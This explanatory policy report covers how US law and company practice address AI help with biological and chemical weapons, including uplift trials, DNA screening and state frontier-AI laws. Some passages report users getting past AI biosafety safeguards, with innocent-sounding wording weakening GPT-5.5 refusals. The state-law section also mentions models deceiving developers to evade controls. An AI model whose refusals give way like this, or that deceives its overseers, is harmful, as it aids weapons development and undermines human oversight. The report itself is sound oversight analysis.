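# How the United States Regulates Biological and Chemical Weapons Risk from AI

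## From an idea to a weapon: where AI enters and what the law already covered

A biological weapon uses a microbe, a virus or a toxin to cause disease or death. A chemical weapon uses a chemical's toxic properties to cause harm. Congress made both a federal crime in the 1990s. Since October 2023, federal and state governments have added rules out of concern that artificial intelligence (AI) may let more people make such weapons, or let people who are already capable make worse ones. States have passed laws on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. A federal office tests some of those models by agreement with their developers, and the White House has set conditions on how recipients of federal research money buy synthetic DNA.

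Making a weapon is a long process, and AI helps with some steps much more than others, so how much any of these rules can prevent depends a good deal on which steps it affects.

### The stages between intent and harm

Building and using a biological or chemical weapon involves roughly five stages: planning the project, choosing a design (an organism or molecule, which may already exist), acquiring materials and equipment, producing the agent, and releasing it. An AI system can help directly with planning and design because they mostly involve working with information. The other stages are physical work, so its help there is mostly advice.

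Language models and open-source biological tools can help a person search the literature, reason through laboratory protocols and troubleshoot, according to *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a policy study from Harvard University's Belfer Center. Troubleshooting belongs to the production stage, when a person whose experiment has failed can describe the failure and ask what went wrong. The Belfer Center treats this help as a partial substitute for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up over years at the bench. How good a substitute it is remains less clear, because the research groups SecureBio and RAND found that language models frequently gave incorrect advice to participants in a 2025 laboratory trial, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

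The physical stages remain a serious obstacle. A DNA sequence from an AI model is a prediction, and someone has to make the DNA and test it to learn whether it has any practical use. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a Congressional Research Service briefing updated in November 2026, makes this point. The Belfer Center lists laboratories, trained people, specialised equipment, DNA suppliers and experimental testing as remaining barriers, though it judges that they are weakening.

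In one experiment, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds. The cost of producing a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, counting only the reaction components. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that people still had to keep the laboratory running. The result is also rather weak evidence about what a lone person could do with a dangerous agent, because it comes from two well-equipped companies producing a test protein.

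### Chatbots and biological AI models

Two quite different kinds of software go under the name of AI here, and a law written for one can easily miss the other.

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and answer questions in ordinary language. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and statutes usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them. People can use general-purpose models without knowing any biology, so the usual concern is uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task beyond what other available resources would allow.

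A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. The Belfer Center gives two examples: AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together in complexes, and Evo 2, which models sequences on the scale of whole genomes. The output is a structure or a sequence without instructions, which a trained biologist might know how to use but a novice would not. The worry is therefore more that these models expand what an expert could make than that they increase the number of people who could cause harm.

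The Belfer Center regards lower barriers as the most immediate risk and AI-assisted design of pathogens as the gravest one in the long term. But it considers the design of viruses a nearer prospect, because their genomes are short and easier to synthesise than those of more complex organisms. A study by researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in *Science* in August 2026, partly supports this. The Hindustan Times reports that AI designed the genomes of 16 functional viruses. Those viruses infect bacteria, and the work may lead to new treatments. The study shows that AI can contribute to the design of a complete working virus, but not how well the method would work for viruses that infect people.

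### The model, the user and the supply chain

A rule can take hold of the AI model, of the person using it, or of the physical goods that a weapon requires.

Rules on the model apply to its developer. They can require the company to test for dangerous capabilities, build in refusals and other safeguards, or publish a safety framework, a written policy stating which capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. Regulating one company this way covers all of its customers, but it depends on the company keeping control of the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so whoever downloads it decides whether the safeguards stay in place.

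Rules on users depend on who the user is and what the work is for. A developer might reserve certain capabilities for verified scientists, or a government might withhold research money from laboratories that do especially risky experiments. But a person's identity does not always indicate their purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that people had got around its biological safeguards, including those meant to keep out users from certain regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

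Supply-chain rules bind the companies that sell DNA, laboratory machines or chemicals, and they apply equally whether the buyer got the idea from a chatbot, a biological AI model or a textbook. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supply company, describes the usual check in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier first compares the order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins, a step called order screening. If something matches, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, which is called customer screening.

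DNA has become the main object of such rules because laboratories can now order it made from a written sequence. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, whose order carries the genetic instructions. Making DNA, or its close relative RNA, to order is called nucleic acid synthesis. A customer sends the sequence as a file, and the supplier's instruments link the nucleotides into a single strand, which then serves as the pattern for its matching strand. Vaccine makers and ordinary research laboratories depend on this service, but it also lets a person start from a sequence instead of a sample. Researchers demonstrated this in 2002 when they built a virus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of American screening with that event.

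A benchtop synthesizer does the same job inside the buyer's own laboratory. Federal guidance also uses the term for machines that stand on the floor, provided the seller intends them for researchers to use themselves or through a shared facility in their institution, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. Once such a machine is installed, no outside supplier sees the sequences it makes. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that controls on commercial suppliers therefore do not cover these machines. A rule therefore has to apply to the sale of the machine or to its software.

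### The law that was already there

Congress passed Section 175 of Title 18 in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, the international treaty against such weapons. The section, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and the sentence can be any term of years or life. The wording of this main offence was still the same in 2026.

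In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence of knowingly possessing an agent of a type, or in a quantity, that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Prosecutors can bring this charge without proving that the defendant planned to attack anyone.

The chemical counterpart is section 229, *Prohibited activities*, which Congress added to the U.S. Code through the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. It forbids developing, producing, acquiring, possessing, using or threatening to use a chemical weapon. Offenders can be imprisoned for any term of years, and if their action kills someone, the punishment is death or life imprisonment. The Attorney General may also sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, which requires the government to prove its case only by a preponderance of the evidence.

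Industry depends on toxic chemicals, so Congress could not simply ban them. Instead, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the chapter make a chemical's legal status depend on its intended use. A toxic chemical and its precursors (the chemicals used to make it) count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose.

Neither ban needed amending to cover a criminal who uses AI. A person who builds a weapon with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as one who worked from library books. Section 229 also forbids assisting "any person" to break it, and section 175 forbids assisting a foreign state or an organisation, but both require the helper to act knowingly. On an ordinary reading, a company that sells chatbot subscriptions to millions of strangers does not knowingly assist the one who turns out to be dangerous. Neither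 section requires a developer or a DNA supplier to check anything in advance.

The Federal Select Agent Program tries to prevent misuse by licensing possession of dangerous agents. It grew out of a 1995 case in which a microbiologist misrepresented his reasons for buying three vials of a dangerous bacterium, and a court convicted him of mail and wire fraud, according to the program's *About Us*. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list dangerous agents and register the facilities that transfer them. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress specified who may not have access to the agents and ordered stronger regulations that also covered threats to animals and plants.

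The list now has 63 agents and toxins, and officials review it at least every two years. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention oversee those that threaten people, and a division of the Department of Agriculture oversees those that threaten animals and plants. The two share oversight of those in both groups. A laboratory must register before it works with a listed agent, and each person who will have access must first pass a security risk assessment by the FBI. Inspectors visit laboratories, sometimes unannounced. A laboratory must promptly report any theft, loss or release. The program can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration or refer the matter for civil or criminal penalties. Under section 175b of the 2013 edition of the code, knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison.

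In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities and 8,902 active risk assessments, and it denied access to 18 people. It carried out 196 inspections that year, received no reports of theft, and did not suspend or revoke any registrations. The program reports no confirmed theft of a select agent from a registered entity since 2003. This is a good record, but it covers only laboratories that applied for permission and would not include a person who means harm and never applies.

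According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond those of the Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. Section 175 carries heavier penalties, but it punishes weapons and unjustified possession and sets no operating rules for laboratories or suppliers. A mix of federal law, guidance and self-governance covers everything else, and it varies with the experiment and the organism.

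AI creates two problems for this arrangement. A list of names cannot include an organism that nobody has designed yet. Registration also begins with possession of a listed agent, well after a chatbot might give advice or a biological model might produce a design. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has not enacted legislation establishing broad regulatory authority over AI, in biology or generally.

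### October 2023 to November 2026

Most of the federal measures since October 2023 are executive policy, which a president can issue without Congress and a successor can withdraw. The administration that took office in January 2025 undid or reopened several of them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that support for DNA screening has nonetheless survived across administrations. She attributes this partly to a rare bipartisan agreement on national security and partly to the industry's wish for binding rules.

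- 13 October 2023: The Department of Health and Human Services publishes its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which is voluntary.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which directs federal work on both model testing and DNA screening.
- 29 April 2024: The White House science office releases its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a condition of federal life sciences funding.
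- May 2024: The same office issues a policy on the oversight of research with dangerous pathogens.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let a federal institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 5 May 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14292, which requires agencies to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records, and also the 2024 research policy.
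- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which includes gene synthesis screening, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier developers.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, also on frontier developers.
- July 2026: The White House releases its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which replaces the research policy of 2024.
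- 5 November 2026: The White House issues its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which limits recipients of federal life sciences money to certified DNA suppliers and, NTI reports, takes full effect in October 2027.

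## How much AI helps: trials, tests and company assessments

Most of the measures taken since October 2023 are based on the assumption that AI gives a would-be attacker some help. Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about how much it helps, depending on whether they tested the AI model alone, a person at a computer or a person at a laboratory bench.

### How researchers measure uplift

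An uplift trial compares two groups of people attempting the same task. The control group can use the internet but no AI, and the treatment group can use both. If the researchers assign enough people at random, the groups should be alike in everything except access to AI, so a clear difference in results is probably due to AI. The control group needs the internet because much biological information is already online, and a chatbot that only repeats it gives no uplift.

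Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that calls for similar skills, called a proxy. For example, they might ask novices to produce a virus that biologists routinely use as a tool. How much researchers can learn from the result depends on how realistic the proxy is.

Written tests are much cheaper than laboratory trials. Researchers put questions to a model and compare its score with that of human experts. This can show whether the model knows why an experiment failed, but not whether a novice would think to ask or would notice a wrong answer. Computer-based tasks include human participants and suit the planning and design stages of a weapons project, but they don't test practical laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive. Laboratory trials test whether people can turn a model's advice into physical results, but they take months, so the models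 tested tend to be out of date by the time the findings are published.

The early trials tested only written plans. In 2024, RAND compared teams that planned biological attacks with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, according to Longterm Wiki's *Is EA Biosecurity Work Limited to Restricting LLM Biological Use?*. That result applied to the models available then and is now mostly of historical interest.

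AI companies were slow to run such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. With groups that small, one or two unusually able people could shift the result. Still, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025.

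### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best evidence about physical work comes from a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

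The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. They received a goal for each one and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and had to work out the rest. The researchers publicly registered their main outcome before the trial began, so that they could not choose a more flattering measure afterwards. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

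The main outcome was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance (68.8% against 55.3%). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), and people with AI finished that task about six days sooner.

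Success rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it do not prove that AI made no difference, because only nine people finished. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent both with AI more than doubling the chance of success and with AI cutting it by three quarters.

The tasks proved much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. A separate panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

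After the main analysis, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that the success rate with AI on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. These figures deserve less weight than the registered outcome because the team chose the method afterwards, but they probably give the fairest summary of the trial, which is that a modest benefit is likely, no benefit is possible, and a very large one is unlikely for those models and those users.

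The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers divided the tasks after the first into 22 smaller steps, and the share of participants who completed each step was higher in the AI group than in the control group for 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly says that the trial gives some confidence that AI had no large effect on the hardest measure, and that there were signs of modest help with individual tasks.

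The work was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the steps into one continuous process. It was harder in others, because they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which also had a representative on the advisory board. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

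### Why the novices gained so little

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge and that a chatbot cannot teach manual skill. Some of the trial's results support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which makes sense if people learn these techniques by watching them. Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than lighter users.

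But bad advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a study by SecureBio and RAND, analyzes the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It concentrates on the cloning task, especially the step of choosing suitable pieces of DNA from a supplied set. This step needs no manual skill, so a language model should be able to help with it.

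The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Another four had chosen correctly but used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate based on the original count.

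The 41% may be too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and nobody can know how the others would have done with the right materials. Even so, the analysis considerably weakens the idea that manual skill was the only obstacle. It also fits an odd result from the trial, in which the AI group did worse at only one of 22 steps, finishing the cloning task.

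The difference matters because developers can correct wrong advice by improving their models, whereas a lack of lab practice is harder to fix with software. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and cope better with badly worded questions. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This remains a prediction, because novices would still have to carry out the better advice in the lab.

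Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Companies still run their own trials, such as the one on creative biology in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but these do not replace a large independent laboratory trial.

### Larger gains at the computer

AI helped novices far more with tasks done at a computer. Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with or without AI.

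Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or to roughly three and a half times the original level. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is an odds ratio, though it is described as how many times more accurate novices with AI were. An odds ratio here divides the odds of a right answer with AI by the odds without it. The gain in accuracy is large, but novices with AI still got more than four answers in five wrong.

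AI gave no advantage on one set of problems, which concerned the design of a virus. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because both groups received the main scientific paper on the method. Participants therefore had to interpret a single paper rather than search the literature, leaving less room for AI to help. Zhang and colleagues are cautious about the result, partly because they accidentally left out some of the instructions.

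The participants had access to models of nearly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so differences between the models explain little of the gap in results. The kind of task explains it better. A model can supply most of a written answer, and the novice only has to recognise it and copy it down. In the laboratory, the novice has to act on the advice for days and notice when something has gone wrong. Even on written tasks, the models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were missing some of the available help.

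In the same study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past its safeguards. This figure is often quoted, but participants who didn't mention difficulty did not necessarily find it easy, and some had experience testing language models. It still suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 did not hinder most people.

AI models have improved faster on written virology tests than in either kind of trial. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, some with images, that SecureBio designed to cover knowledge people usually gain through lab work. In 2025 the leading model scored better than 94% of the expert virologists who took it. In April 2026 SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, with the company's biological content filters switched off, and the model outscored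 every expert, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had.

The table sets the figures that Zhang and colleagues give for novices and experts beside those of SecureBio for GPT-5.5.

| Test | Novices with 2025 models | Experts without AI | GPT-5.5 alone, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 64.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 56.2% |

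The comparison with experts is rough. Experts often answered only some of the questions, and they had 15 to 30 minutes for each, without help from colleagues. The scoring is also strict, since an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement in a list. GPT-5.5's score of 52% is therefore impressive, but it does not mean the model could replace a virologist. Hong and colleagues add that experts write these questions in technical language, while a novice may not know how to describe the problem.

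SecureBio also had three biologists question GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. The model usually refused to give practical help with dangerous requests and kept to general concepts. However, innocent-sounding wording could weaken the refusals, and some refusals still contained useful information. SecureBio concluded that this behaviour probably limits how much the model can help a novice and leaves it more useful to experienced people, who can do a lot with a general direction.

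### The companies' own capability levels

Developers use the capability levels in their safety frameworks to make decisions based on evidence like this. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. In July 2025 OpenAI applied this level to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way, so the decision is not proof that the model is dangerous.

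Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. CB-1 concerns existing weapons. A model has this capability if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, gives this definition and records that Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview probably had this capability. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model has this capability if it could stand in for the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

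CB-2 has become the harder threshold to assess. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to the summary in *Claude Fable 5*. Despite placing Mythos 5 below CB-2, the company thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), the company's report of its test results, treats it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. This is mainly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise. The company released it with the same expanded biological safeguards it had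 applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy, so "below CB-2" may not have meant quite the same thing in September as in June. A company that writes its own standard can revise it, sometimes for good reasons, but revisions make findings harder to compare over time.

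Outside checks on these findings are fairly limited. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two external testers, Frontier Design and the non-profit METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The summary of the system card cites outside testing to support its conclusion about AI research, but not its conclusion about weapons. For an earlier model, Anthropic listed adversarial testing with CAISI, the federal testing office, among its biological evaluations.

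MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines the public evidence behind Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. One concern it raises is the company's dependence on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Expert exercises may well be the best way to judge whether a model can replace an expert, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them, and a company releasing a new model every few weeks may also struggle to repeat them. SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are an outside measurement of what the model knows, but they do not settle whether it would enable a novice to make a weapon, which is what OpenAI's "High" level concerns.

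### The dispute over the size of the risk

People who accept all of these results still disagree about how worried to be, and much of the disagreement is about who would benefit.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience offers less protection than policymakers suppose, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The paper draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. The 2025 trial partly supports its argument, since more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. The trial also counts against it, because about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though somebody else had equipped the laboratory.

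Others think novices are the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more for the gravest risks, those that threaten humanity's survival. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI amplifies expertise people already have and does not remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. The experts in that report see organisations with laboratories and trained staff as the more immediate danger, whereas the Belfer Center sees lower barriers as the more immediate danger.

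This disagreement matters in practice because some safeguards are more likely to stop novices than trained scientists. A chatbot's refusal may stop a novice, as may a DNA supplier that asks which institution the order is for. A trained scientist needs the chatbot less and, if employed at a recognised laboratory, can give the supplier a satisfactory answer. Yet the large public trials have studied novices, so there is least evidence about trained scientists, the group that Lentzos worries about most.

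Actual cases also leave open how much AI helps. In 2025, police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others were said to have used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information on making a deadly toxin. Digi24 reports that it is unclear whether the answers contributed to the alleged attempt.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, has tried to connect trial results to the risk of an outbreak. In its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the 2025 trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their views moved closer together after they saw the trial's actual results and one another's forecasts. A fivefold effect is well above the upper limit of 2.62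 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the models of mid-2025. Only another laboratory trial could show whether the models of late 2026 would come nearer to a fivefold effect.

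## State laws on the developers of frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the companies that train the most capable AI models. The laws leave developers to test for dangerous capabilities however they choose, but require the largest ones to publish a summary of the results and follow the safety framework they have written. None of the three legislatures tried to settle how much these models would help an attacker, and the evidence on that is still thin.

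California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier developers, after an earlier bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on the developers of large models (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). He thought the bill too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). He then convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 is meant to put those recommendations into law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

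When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have since modeled laws on it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. She had complained that the original imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and the amendments align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

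### Which developers and which harms

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk" and define it in almost the same words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to ..." or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The definition covers models that provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same phrase about weapons and the same figures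 for deaths, injuries and damage.

None of the laws defines "expert-level", but they exclude information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from another source. This exclusion is close to the idea behind the control group in an uplift trial. It is easy to apply to a fact in a textbook but harder to apply to troubleshooting, because a model's explanation of why one person's experiment failed has no exact counterpart in a library, even if each piece of it does. A court would have to decide whether those separate pieces are similar enough to the explanation for the exclusion to apply.

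The threshold for harm is also fairly high. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, so a similar attack with a model's help would meet the definition only if it also caused enough serious injuries or property damage.

The laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties relevant to weapons risk apply only to large frontier developers. Frontier developers with less revenue must still report incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, such as its languages and intended uses, but they do not have to disclose whether they tested it for biological risks.

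The threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate a model's training computation in advance, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risks too. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. An analysis cited by Mondaq projected that about 30 models would exceed the current threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The requirement that a model be general-purpose probably excludes most biological AI models, however much computation they use.

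### The duties, from framework to audit

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York therefore has a somewhat stronger argument against a developer whose framework is vague. The framework requirement in Illinois takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

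The laws require developers to test models for biological and chemical dangers only indirectly. Each developer must explain in its framework how it assesses its models against its thresholds, and must then do what the framework describes. The developer therefore chooses both the test and the score that counts as dangerous.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card is enough if it contains this information. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. All three laws allow publication on release day, so a developer does not have to show outsiders the biological results in time for them to object to the release.

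The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but it must generally describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is sensible in biology, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker, but redaction also makes the published results harder to check.

Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send the state a confidential summary of those assessments, normally every three months.

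California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines matter less for biological weapons than they seem to, because three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On the plain wording, the theft of the weights of a model with dangerous biological capabilities is not reportable until somebody is hurt. The same is true if a user gets past the safeguards and obtains serious help with a weapon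 but has not yet used it. Security agencies would surely want to know about both cases well before anyone is hurt.

Employees may be the only people who know that a published summary leaves out the worst test result. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee each month on their response to the complaint. If an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Other employees have only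 the state's general whistleblower protections.

New York's final law omits the whistleblower protections and audits that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an official version from before enactment, gives safety staff rights similar to California's. The enacted law also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law.

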